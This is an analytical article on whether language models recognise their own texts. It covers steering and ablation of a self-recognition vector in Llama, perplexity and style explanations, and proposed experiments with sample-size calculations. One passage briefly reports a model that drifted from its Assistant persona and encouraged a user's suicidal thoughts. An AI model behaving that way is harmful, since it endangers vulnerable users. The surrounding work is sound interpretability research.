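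A tool that translates activations into words gives some support to the second interpretation. The tokens it linked to the vector are about who wrote a text rather than its style. They include "my", "I" and "match" at the positive end, and "their", "different" and "other" at the negative end.

### Steering Llama's answers

Adding the vector to Llama's activations made it label texts as its own, and subtracting the vector made it label them as not its own. At layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the model, adding or subtracting the vector at three to six times its length worked essentially every time, whoever had written the text. The effect appeared suddenly at layer 14, peaked at layer 16 and then quickly faded.

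Steering also changed longer answers. When asked who had written a news report about lawsuits over the US election, Llama normally suggested a journalist. With the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

A vector that made Llama agree with everything could have produced the same claims, so Ackerman and Panickssery tested theirs on unrelated yes-or-no tasks, including one about recognising people's names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on the name task, but subtracting it strongly enough had a modest effect. They suggest that the opposite direction represents "not self", which would overlap with other kinds of negation.

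They also told Llama that someone else had written a text and asked whether it agreed, so that answering "no" meant claiming the text. Llama normally answered "yes". Adding the vector changed its answer to "no", but only when "no" was option A. When "yes" was option A, the vector couldn't overcome Llama's existing preference for "yes". In some other tests, the vector seemed to push Llama towards the letter A, so the fourth step had not removed every trace of the answer words.

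The most revealing control used questions about identity instead of authorship. When asked whether it was Optimus Prime, which the prompt described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla, Llama normally answered that someone else was. Adding the vector made it claim to be the robot, and subtracting the vector made it deny being LLaMA, Meta's assistant. Neither question included any text to recognise, so the vector must affect Llama's claims about itself more generally.

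Steering shows that the vector can control Llama's answer, but not that Llama uses the vector to recognise its own texts. A model that claims every text no longer distinguishes its own from others, and Zhou and colleagues also point out that this kind of steering doesn't improve recognition. Steering along an entropy direction had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 70B's claims. Both methods alter the activations artificially, whereas G. and Lindsey patched the cache with activations from another real prompt.

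### What removing the vector changes

Ablation, which means removing the vector, is a better test of whether Llama normally relies on it. Ackerman and Panickssery removed it at layer 16, just before Llama answered, using the same kind of subtraction that had cleaned the vector. On three datasets, Llama's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. Removing the vector did not affect the unrelated tasks or the base model. They conclude that the chat model relies on the vector to recognise its own texts.

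However, Llama claimed fewer of the human texts as well as fewer of its own. If ablation had only destroyed its ability to recognise its writing, it would have claimed fewer of its own texts and more of the human ones, until the two rates met. The fall in both rates means that Llama's general tendency to claim texts weakened. It may also have become worse at telling the texts apart, but we can't tell from the overall fall.

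The table illustrates the problem with invented rates. It assumes equal numbers of own and human texts.

| | Own texts claimed | Human texts claimed | All texts claimed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.51 |
| After, if only the threshold moves | 38% | 21% | 29.5% | 0.50 |
| After, if recognition also disappears | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 0 |

Before ablation, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.253, or 0.51. If the rates fall to 38% and 21%, z(0.38) is −0.305 and z(0.21) is −0.806, so d′ is −0.305 + 0.806, or 0.50. Llama would claim far fewer texts but distinguish its own from human ones about as well as before. If both rates fell to 29.5% instead, it would claim as many texts in total as it would at 38% and 21%, but d′ would be 0 because it could no longer distinguish its own texts from human ones.

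The unrelated tasks show that ablation doesn't make Llama say "no" to everything, but it could still make Llama say "no" more often to questions about authorship, so these tasks don't settle which of these happened.

Such a shift could easily come from the method. Ablation sets the activations to zero along the vector, and zero may not be a neutral value. As an invented example, suppose the activations along the vector average 1.2 for Llama's own texts and 0.8 for human ones, and Llama labels a text as its own when the value is above 1.0. Zero is below the threshold for both, so ablation would push Llama towards labelling every text as someone else's. Replacing the value with its average across all the texts, instead of zero, would avoid this.

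Asvin G. describes the vector as causal for claims of authorship but says that the earlier work did not establish how the model identifies its text. This is a fair reading of the ablation result, since Llama's answer depends on the vector but the information that determines which texts it claims may come from somewhere else.

### Changing only the text being read

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the vector while Llama was still reading the text. In both the chat and base models, the activations pointed slightly further along the vector when Llama read its own texts than when it read human ones, but they predicted the answer only in the chat model. The more one of its own texts activated the vector, the more probability the chat model put on having written it, with a correlation of 0.108 for continuations and 0.154 for Quora answers. For human texts, the correlations between activation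 and denying authorship were −0.125 and −0.141. All four correlations are statistically reliable, but each accounts for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in Llama's answers.

They then added the vector at every layer to every token of the text Llama was judging, but not at the position where Llama gave its answer. They call this "colouring" the text. Llama became more likely to claim it had written a text when the text was coloured in the positive direction, and less likely when it was coloured in the negative direction.

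Colouring also worked on pairs, which is harder to explain as response bias. Llama had to answer "1" or "2", so a general bias towards saying "mine" would not have favoured either text. Colouring one text could still make Llama switch its choice, so the vector must have changed how Llama judged that text relative to the other. But it might have made the text seem more like Llama's writing, more like any assistant's writing, or just better, which would change the choice if Llama used the quality heuristic.

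Colouring adds far more of the vector than a text normally contains. To see how much Llama relies on the amount already present, the researchers removed the vector from the tokens of both texts and counted how often this lowered the probability of the correct answer. If the removal did not affect Llama's accuracy, the probability should fall about half the time.

| Format | Continuations | Quora answers |
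|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| Pairs | 52.9% | 55.9% |

Three of the four figures are reliably above 50%, but the 52.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.12). These figures are better evidence of use than the fall in claims because they are based on the probability of the right answer. A general reluctance to say "mine" would lower that probability for the model's own texts and raise it for human ones, and with equal numbers of each, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

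The effect is small, though. Even in the best case, removing the vector hurt Llama's performance in only 58.1% of trials, and the figures don't show how far the probability fell. Ackerman and Panickssery had expected a limited effect, since a vector built from a few hundred short texts is unlikely to capture everything Llama detects in writing. That is reasonable, but it means most of the information Llama uses while reading could lie outside the vector.

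The researchers propose that the vector has different roles in different layers. In layers 4 to 6, it responds to features of the text, even when nobody has asked about authorship. Between layers 14 and 16, the chat model turns this information into a decision about whether it is the author. The correlation between the vector's activation and Llama's answer rises sharply over these layers. It doesn't rise in the base model, or in the chat model without the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Removing the vector after layer 16 has no effect, which fits the idea that the decision is complete by then.

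This is a plausible account of how features of the text could affect the answer. The evidence supports the part about how the model decides much better than the part about how it reads the text. Steering with the vector or removing it just before the answer has a large effect, but removing it while the model reads the text barely changes the result.

### Llama's own style or a friendly voice

Even if Llama uses the vector while reading, the vector might represent something other than Llama's style. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the texts with the strongest positive activations were cheerful and conversational, such as one offering reassurance about regaining control of one's personal life and another praising the kindness of donating socks. The texts with the strongest negative activations were hostile or technical, such as an online comment telling people to stop replying and an academic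 summary about computing infrastructure.

A vector for friendliness would produce this pattern. Ackerman and Panickssery reply that these are the kinds of text that post-training teaches Llama to produce and to avoid. Llama could then use friendliness, like length, as a sign that it wrote a text, which would be a crude form of knowledge about its own style.

The base model's early layers also respond more to self-written text, so Llama didn't need post-training to detect the relevant features. Post-training seems to have connected those features to the answer "me". This could have happened because Llama learned how it writes, or because training rewarded friendly answers and Llama came to treat anything good as its own. Testing a model trained to be blunt could distinguish these explanations, because it should identify blunt texts as its own only if it knew its style.

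Very strong steering somewhat supports the connection with quality. When Ackerman and Panickssery steered Llama with the vector at 18 times its length and asked for the Roman numeral for five, Llama produced nonsense full of the word "good". When they used 16 times the length and asked for the best AI assistant, it repeated "I am good" dozens of times. They accept that "good" seems to be part of what the vector represents.

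The nonsense also contained many uses of "I", while steering in the opposite direction produced many uses of "it". At lower strengths, the vector didn't make Llama name itself as the best assistant, so it can't simply represent a tendency to take credit. The extreme steering that produced the nonsense pushes activations far outside their normal range, so its output is weak evidence. But we would expect a mixture of "good" and "I" in a model that claims good writing as its own.

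A vector for Llama's general style should also point in a similar direction whichever texts researchers use to build it. Ackerman and Panickssery built a separate vector from each of their four datasets and compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Datasets | Similarity |
|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail and XSUM | 0.90 |
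| XSUM and DOLLY | 0.86 |
| CNN/DailyMail and DOLLY | 0.85 |
| XSUM and continuations | 0.51 |
| CNN/DailyMail and continuations | 0.50 |
| DOLLY and continuations | 0.49 |

The three vectors from summaries and similar answers are close to each other, but the one from continuations is quite different. A cosine similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which is still much closer than random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, whose similarity would be close to zero. The vectors therefore share something, but a large part of each depends on the kind of text.

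Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the lower similarity to how different the continuations are from the other texts. They also translated an average of the summary and continuation vectors into words, many of which were connected with "self" and "other". They take this as a sign that what the vectors share concerns self-recognition.

But all four vectors come from prompts that asked Llama to choose between "me" and "someone else", and a shared direction for giving one of those answers would produce the same words. The features of Llama's writing could then be in the parts of the vectors that differ between datasets. This would be consistent with Llama using different clues for different kinds of text, but it would leave little evidence that Llama stores a single description of its style.

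The vector may also represent how assistants write in general, because every pair behind it contrasts Llama's text with a human's. The pairs use human text because Llama could barely distinguish its own texts from other chat models' once their lengths were equal. The vector could overlap with the direction that Lu and colleagues found between the default Assistant and characters such as ghosts and bards. That direction affects much more than authorship. In one conversation, a model drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the direction reduced the problem.

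Llama may confuse its texts with other models' because the models had similar post-training, as Ackerman and Panickssery argue. But their method of building the vector did not require it to capture how Llama's writing differs from Claude's or GPT-4's.

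## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most experiments on self-recognition test one or two explanations at a time. The table gives the predictions of all eight explanations for seven tests. Unless otherwise noted in a column, the judge reads finished texts in a new conversation, and the comparison texts come from other companies' chat models.

| Explanation | Pairs matched on length, quality and perplexity | Texts by sibling models | Own wording and human content, or the reverse | An outside model given the same texts | Two copies trained into opposite styles | d′ falls on removing | Exchanging activations between matched texts |
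|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Chance | Depends on the cue | Claims whichever has the cue | Does as well | Both claim the same text | Length or layout | No effect |
| Quality | Chance | Claims the better model's | Claims the better one | Does as well | Both claim the same text | Perceived quality | No effect |
| Reputation | Chance | Chance | Claims the more polished one | Does as well | Both claim the same text | Company identity | No effect |
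| Simple likelihood | Chance | Above chance | Claims the more predictable one | Does worse | Each claims its own | Surprise | No effect |
| Comparative likelihood | Above chance | Above chance | Claims its own wording | Does worse | Each claims its own | Relative surprise | Verdict follows the text |
| Match to the Assistant persona | Chance | Chance | Claims its own wording | Does as well | Both claim the more Assistant-like text | Likeness to the Assistant | No effect |
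| Intention memory | Above chance only with the request | Above chance only with the request | Claims its own content | Does worse only with the request | Chance | The stored plan | Verdict follows the request |
| Own-style knowledge | Above chance | Above chance if it knows its version's style | Claims its own wording | Does worse or as well | Each claims its own | What sets its texts apart | Verdict follows the text |

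The rows for comparative likelihood and own-style knowledge are almost the same because comparing likelihoods is one way for a model to use information about its style. The tests are mainly useful for separating these two explanations from the other six.

### Matched pairs

A researcher could start with 1,000 prompts and nine models: the model under test and eight chat models from other companies. Each model answers every prompt five times. After stripping headings and bullet points, the researcher picks a rival at random for each prompt and looks for a pair that meets three conditions:

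1. The two texts differ by less than 5% in their number of tokens.
2. When asked only which text is better, the judge gives each a probability between 45% and 55%, averaged over both orders.
3. The judge's log perplexity, measured with the request in the prompt, differs by less than 0.05 nats between the two texts.

The researcher sets these limits before seeing any answers about authorship. The judge then picks one text as its own, once with the original request and once without it.

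A score above chance without the request would rule out length, raw predictability, a remembered plan and any preference shown in the judge's ratings as explanations. It would leave comparative likelihood, own-style knowledge and any unmatched cue, such as punctuation. The detectors in *Frontier models need only one text* associated Claude with spaces around dashes, and GPT with curly quotation marks and missing Oxford commas. These surface cues are also part of each model's style, so removing them makes the test stricter than the definition of own-style knowledge requires.

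Matching texts on the judge's perplexity can remove the stylistic differences it could use to recognise its own writing. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge's log perplexity averages 0.8 nats on its own texts and 1.0 on a rival's, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each. Most matched pairs will lie near 0.9, so they will combine texts in which the judge wrote less like itself than usual with texts in which the rival wrote more like the judge. Passing this test would be impressive, but failing it would be only weak evidence that the judge can't recognise its usual style. The researcher should therefore report the score after each stage of matching. The researcher could also match on a third model's perplexity, which equalises the difficulty of the content but keeps whatever is specific to the judge.

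The researcher can also choose pairs from the same pool of texts in which the judge's own text is shorter, rated lower by the judge and harder for the judge to predict. A judge that picked the longer, better or more predictable text would score below 50% on these pairs, so a score above 50% would count against all three explanations.

Existing results for Llama 3 8B come close to the matched test. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, the model's own news summaries were about as predictable to it as Llama 2 13B's, with the lower perplexity in 46% of pairs from CNN/DailyMail and 53% from XSUM. When the texts were of equal length, it mostly could not tell its own from those of other chat models.

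In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) removed cues from programs instead of matching them. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved short Python problems and then tried to pick out their own solutions. Across 14 pairings of judge and rival, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was longer.

Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments, type hints and docstrings (notes that explain what a function does) and gave local variables neutral names. The programs passed the same tests as before, but GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. They re-ran twelve comparisons in all, including some in which a judge had to find a named model's program. Ten gave accuracies between 44% and 58%, none reliably different from chance, and the other two reflected differences in length that the clean-up had left. Yet a simple trained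 classifier still separated GPT-5's cleaned programs from other models' 93% to 96% of the time, so most of GPT-5's style had survived but the judges did not use it.

This is strong evidence that surface cues explain these models' success with code. It is weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, since GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five. The clean-up may also have made every program look unlike the model's own code, because no model normally names its variables v0 and v1.

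### Siblings, checkpoints and look-alikes

A harder version of the test takes the comparison texts from a smaller model in the judge's family, the judge's previous version, or an earlier checkpoint from its training. If the judge still identifies its own text, it can't be relying on a general idea of AI prose, a company's reputation or a shared Assistant persona. These pairs also need to be matched for quality, because a newer model usually writes better than its predecessor.

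Experiments could also use models from other companies that write like Claude. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that its three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that the developers of both models had trained on Claude's output. If Claude also claimed to have written Kimi's texts, it would be mistaken, but it might be correctly recognising its own style.

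The main risk in testing a judge against sibling models is that it can't identify which version it is. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. If a judge failed to tell its own texts from its siblings', that would leave open whether it can recognise its family's style.

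A judge can also take a pattern that holds for one model and wrongly apply it to another in the same family. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which one Opus had written. GPT-5.3-Codex was right 7.8% of the time. It tended to attribute the program with a docstring to Claude. That would have been a good rule for Claude Haiku 4.5, which included a docstring in 98% of its solutions, but Opus included one in only 7 of 257.

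To detect such mistakes, Barkhordar and Thapa asked about each author separately. A judge that guesses will assign different programs to the two authors half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 75.1% of these pairs and swapped the names in 68.1% of all pairs, so it could tell the two styles apart. A sibling test should likewise ask "which did you write?" and "which did the other model write?" in separate conversations. It should also randomise the order of any names, because in an early version of the study the names appeared in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from that alone.

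In one discouraging result, Asvin G. found that Llama 3.1 70B identified summaries by its base model, an earlier checkpoint, as its own about as confidently as summaries it had written itself. A fuller test could replace the human author with a sibling model in the two *AwarenessBench* tasks, which separately test whether a model can group texts by author and whether it can identify itself as the author.

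### Separating wording from content

A judge may identify a text as its own because it agrees with what the text says. Varying content and wording independently would show how much this matters. The researcher lists the claims in a human text, in order, and the model writes them up in its default style. People also write up the claims from one of the model's texts in their own words. With the original texts, this gives four combinations of content and wording, which the judge sees one at a time.

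| | Model's content | Human content |
|---|---|---|
| Model's wording | 70% claimed | 64% claimed |
| Human wording | 32% claimed | 26% claimed |

In this invented example, changing the wording lowers the claim rate by 38 points and changing the content lowers it by 6. The judge relies mostly on wording, so agreement with the content and memory of a plan can't explain much of its score. Surface cues, quality and recognition of AI prose remain possible explanations. Replacing the human writers with a second chat model would remove recognition of AI prose as an explanation.

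The rewriting could easily spoil the test, because people who work from a model's list may copy its phrases. Barkhordar and Thapa also cite earlier evidence that a paraphrasing model leaves traces of its own style. The lists should therefore be short notes, and the judge should not write them.

*Frontier models need only one text* used the same four combinations to test whether models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied the prose, and which had supplied the ideas. When people had written up a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose every time and about the ideas 98% of the time. When a model had written up a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 99.3% of the time and about the prose 81.2% of the time. The lower figure is less surprising because some of those texts were human drafts that a model had only lightly edited. At least one current model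 can therefore judge wording and content separately, although the study did not test whether it could identify its own texts.

### An outside model as a baseline

If a model has inside information about how it writes, it should recognise its own texts better than an equally capable outsider with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of comparison to test for privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model can reach, but it tested predictions of behaviour rather than recognition of text.

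*Looking Inward* tested whether models could predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B was fine-tuned on the correct answers about itself, and GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the same number of examples about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

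Testing in both directions matters because one model may simply be better at the task. Write A→B for model A's accuracy on model B. Then

self-advantage = ½ × [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)]

If A or B is generally better, that advantage cancels out. For Llama and GPT-4o, the result is ½ × (16.7 + 12.8), or about 15 percentage points.

In a self-recognition version, models A and B would both read the same labelled samples of A's and B's text, then try to identify each model's text in the same new pairs. If each model identified its own text better than the other model did, that would be evidence against explanations based on length, quality, reputation or anything else the other model can detect. Both kinds of likelihood would remain possible explanations, because only the model that wrote a text can check it against that model's own predictions.

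The two models must also have the same information. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared a model's descriptions of its own choices with an observer's descriptions of them. The model's introspective descriptions scored 0.904 for fidelity, and the observer's scored 0.771. But when the model worked from the same 90 recorded choices as the observer, under the same prompt, it scored only 0.781. The remaining difference of about 0.01 could be due to chance.

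*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models with different training may predict themselves better than each other merely because they differ, without introspecting. The experiment should therefore compare a model's predictions of itself with those made by several other models, from unrelated ones to a near-copy trained from the same base. If the model's advantage shrinks steadily as the other models become more similar to it, similarity explains the advantage better than privileged access does.

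A tie would not show that a model lacks knowledge of its own style, because an outsider may have read enough of Claude's writing to know its style as well as Claude does. The test also needs texts that outsiders find difficult, because Fable 5.2's 99.8% on companies leaves almost no room for an author to do better.

In one of Barkhordar and Thapa's comparisons, a model that had written neither program did much better than the two that had. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's program in 76.2% of the pairs that set it against GPT-5's. Gemini picked out its own program in 50.0% of pairs, and GPT-5 picked out its own in 45.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the names of both models, which may have helped it. It is also related to GPT-5, and its score fell to 57.8% after the clean-up.

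### Training a model into a new style

Suppose a researcher makes two copies of an open model and trains them on the same content, one to write bluntly and the other warmly. Neither copy sees a question about authorship during training. Afterwards, both copies answer new prompts and judge the same pairs of texts, one blunt and one warm in each pair.

If both copies followed the same rule, such as "the longer text is mine", their accuracies would again add up to 100%. If each claimed its own text 65% of the time, the sum would be 130%. No fixed preference for length, quality or famous companies could explain that result, because the copies' claims would have changed along with their styles.

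Simple likelihood could still explain the result, because the blunt copy will also assign higher probability to blunt text. A change in preference could explain it too, if training made the copy favour blunt writing as well as produce it. The researcher can check for both by repeating the analysis on pairs that the judge rates equally and on pairs in which the judge's own text is harder to predict.

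In a related experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This fine-tuning included no questions about the model's new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly followed the change. An ordinary chat model might not do the same, because it hasn't had the earlier training in answering questions about itself.

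Even a small number of authorship labels in the training data could spoil the test. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 7B on the same 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra examples in which news texts were correctly labelled as human or AI. The extra examples improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Anyone running the style experiment should therefore find and remove questions about authorship in the training data.

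A failure would also be ambiguous, because the model might have learned an accurate description of its old style in earlier training, such as "I write warmly", and not updated it after its style changed.

### Scoring ablation by d′

Llama 3 8B claimed authorship less often after ablation, but this could reflect a change in its threshold for claiming it. A better experiment would build the direction from matched pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by another chat model, including texts that the judge got wrong. The researcher would then test new texts, replacing the activations along that direction with their average across all the texts rather than with zero.

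The researcher can score the answers by AUC, the share of all pairings of an own text with a foreign one in which the own text gets the higher probability of "yes". Laubrock converts it to d′ with

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

A change of threshold alone would leave d′ unchanged. If removing the direction brings d′ close to zero, the model was relying on that direction to tell the texts apart.

Removing the candidate direction should lower d′ more than removing random directions of similar importance, and it should not change the model's ratings of quality. Removing the directions for length, surprise, quality and likeness to the Assistant separately would show which explanation fits best. If d′ does not fall, the model may have stored the same information elsewhere. If d′ falls along with performance on every other task, the removal has probably damaged the model's general ability to read text.

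Laubrock also provides a way to check whether d′ and the threshold behave as they should. The experimenter tells the judge in one run that 20% of the texts are its own, and in another that 80% are. From the first run to the second, an ideal judge's log-odds that a text is its own would rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for every text, and its d′ would stay the same. In Laubrock's tests, models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Most post-trained models shifted by more than 2.77 nats, and base models by less.

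### Finding where the verdict is set

Activation exchange replaces the judge's activations on one text with its activations on another. The two texts should be answers to the same request, one by the judge and one by a rival, with the same number of tokens. While the judge processes the rival's answer, the researcher replaces the judge's activations after a chosen layer with those recorded when the judge processed its own answer. The researcher can do this at the token positions of the answer or at those of the question that follows it. Repeating the exchange at every fourth layer would show where in the model the verdict forms.

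At early layers, exchanging the activations at the text positions should change the verdict from "not mine" to "mine", because little information from the text has reached the question positions yet. At later layers, exchanging the activations at the question positions should be enough. The verdict is set roughly at the depth where the second exchange starts to work and the first stops working. A third exchange, of the request's activations alone, tests for intention memory and needs a paired request with the same number of tokens. In G. and Lindsey's experiments, this exchange changed Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts about prefills.

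Because the texts are matched on length, rated quality and perplexity, differences in these cannot explain a change of verdict, but a difference in some unmatched cue still could. The verdict may also change because the mixture of activations is unlike anything the model normally processes. Swapping activations between two of the judge's own texts would help test this, since that swap should not change the verdict.

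Laubrock similarly exchanged activations between checkpoints of the same model as they read the same text. In two models, fine-tuning had changed how well they judged human and AI writing. From about halfway through the layers, this change transferred with the activations at positions after the text, but not with those at positions within it. Laubrock concludes that post-training mostly changed how the models used their representations to produce an answer. If self-recognition works the same way, a model could represent its own style well and still score poorly because of how it produces its answer.

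### How many judgements are enough

To distinguish a true accuracy *p* from 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

independent judgements. For 55%, this is (0.980 + 0.419)²/0.0025, or about 780. For 60%, it is about 190. Barkhordar and Thapa had roughly 210 to 220 pairs in each of their repeated self-recognition tests, enough to detect a true accuracy of about 59%. They accept that their results rule out only large remaining effects.

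Judgements about the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt provides *m* judgements with correlation ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the requirement rises from 780 judgements to about 1,480, spread over 148 prompts. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 2,890 judgements over 289 prompts. A pair shown in both orders should count as one judgement.

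The number of rival models matters even more. A study with one rival can only support a claim about that rival. Suppose the judge's true accuracy varies from rival to rival with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). With five rivals, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many prompts there are. Detecting an average of 55% would take at least 32 rivals, and detecting 60% would take at least eight.

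If a model labels 60% of its own texts and 40% of other texts as its own before an ablation, about 200 texts of each kind would usually be enough to detect a complete loss of d′. This assumes that the texts are independent and that a different set of the same size is used after the ablation. Detecting the loss of half of d′ would take about 800 of each kind in each set.

### A minimum standard

Three results together would justify saying that a model knows its own style:

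1. In pairs matched on length and on the judge's own rating of quality, and without seeing the request, the model picks its own text over those of at least eight other companies' chat models more often than chance. It also does so in pairs where its own text is the harder one for it to predict.
2. Two copies of the model, trained into opposite styles without authorship labels, each claim their own texts when judging the same pairs.
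3. Removing an internal direction brings d′ on the matched pairs close to zero without changing the model's ratings of quality.

The first result addresses length, taste, remembered plans and raw predictability as explanations, and makes a generic Assistant an unlikely one. The second shows that the judge's claims depend on its own style rather than on a fixed rule. The third shows that the model uses the information it holds. A model doesn't have to beat an outsider to meet the standard, because knowledge of its own style need not be private. It doesn't have to beat its siblings either, because it may not know which version it is. Outside researchers can obtain all three results for open models, but they would need the developer's help to obtain the last two for a closed model.

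All three results could also occur if the model only has a style and reacts to text that matches it. Training a copy to write bluntly also makes it assign higher probability to blunt text, so it may identify blunt texts as its own without knowing that it writes bluntly.

One could reply, by comparison with grammar, that a reaction specific enough to pass these tests must carry information about the model's style, even if the model can't state it. The sceptic can answer that knowledge should be useful for more than one task. A model that knows its style should be able to describe it before reading any text, well enough for an outsider to find its writing from the description. Binder and colleagues tested a much easier version of this on models they had trained to predict themselves. Asked how long their own responses would be, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.
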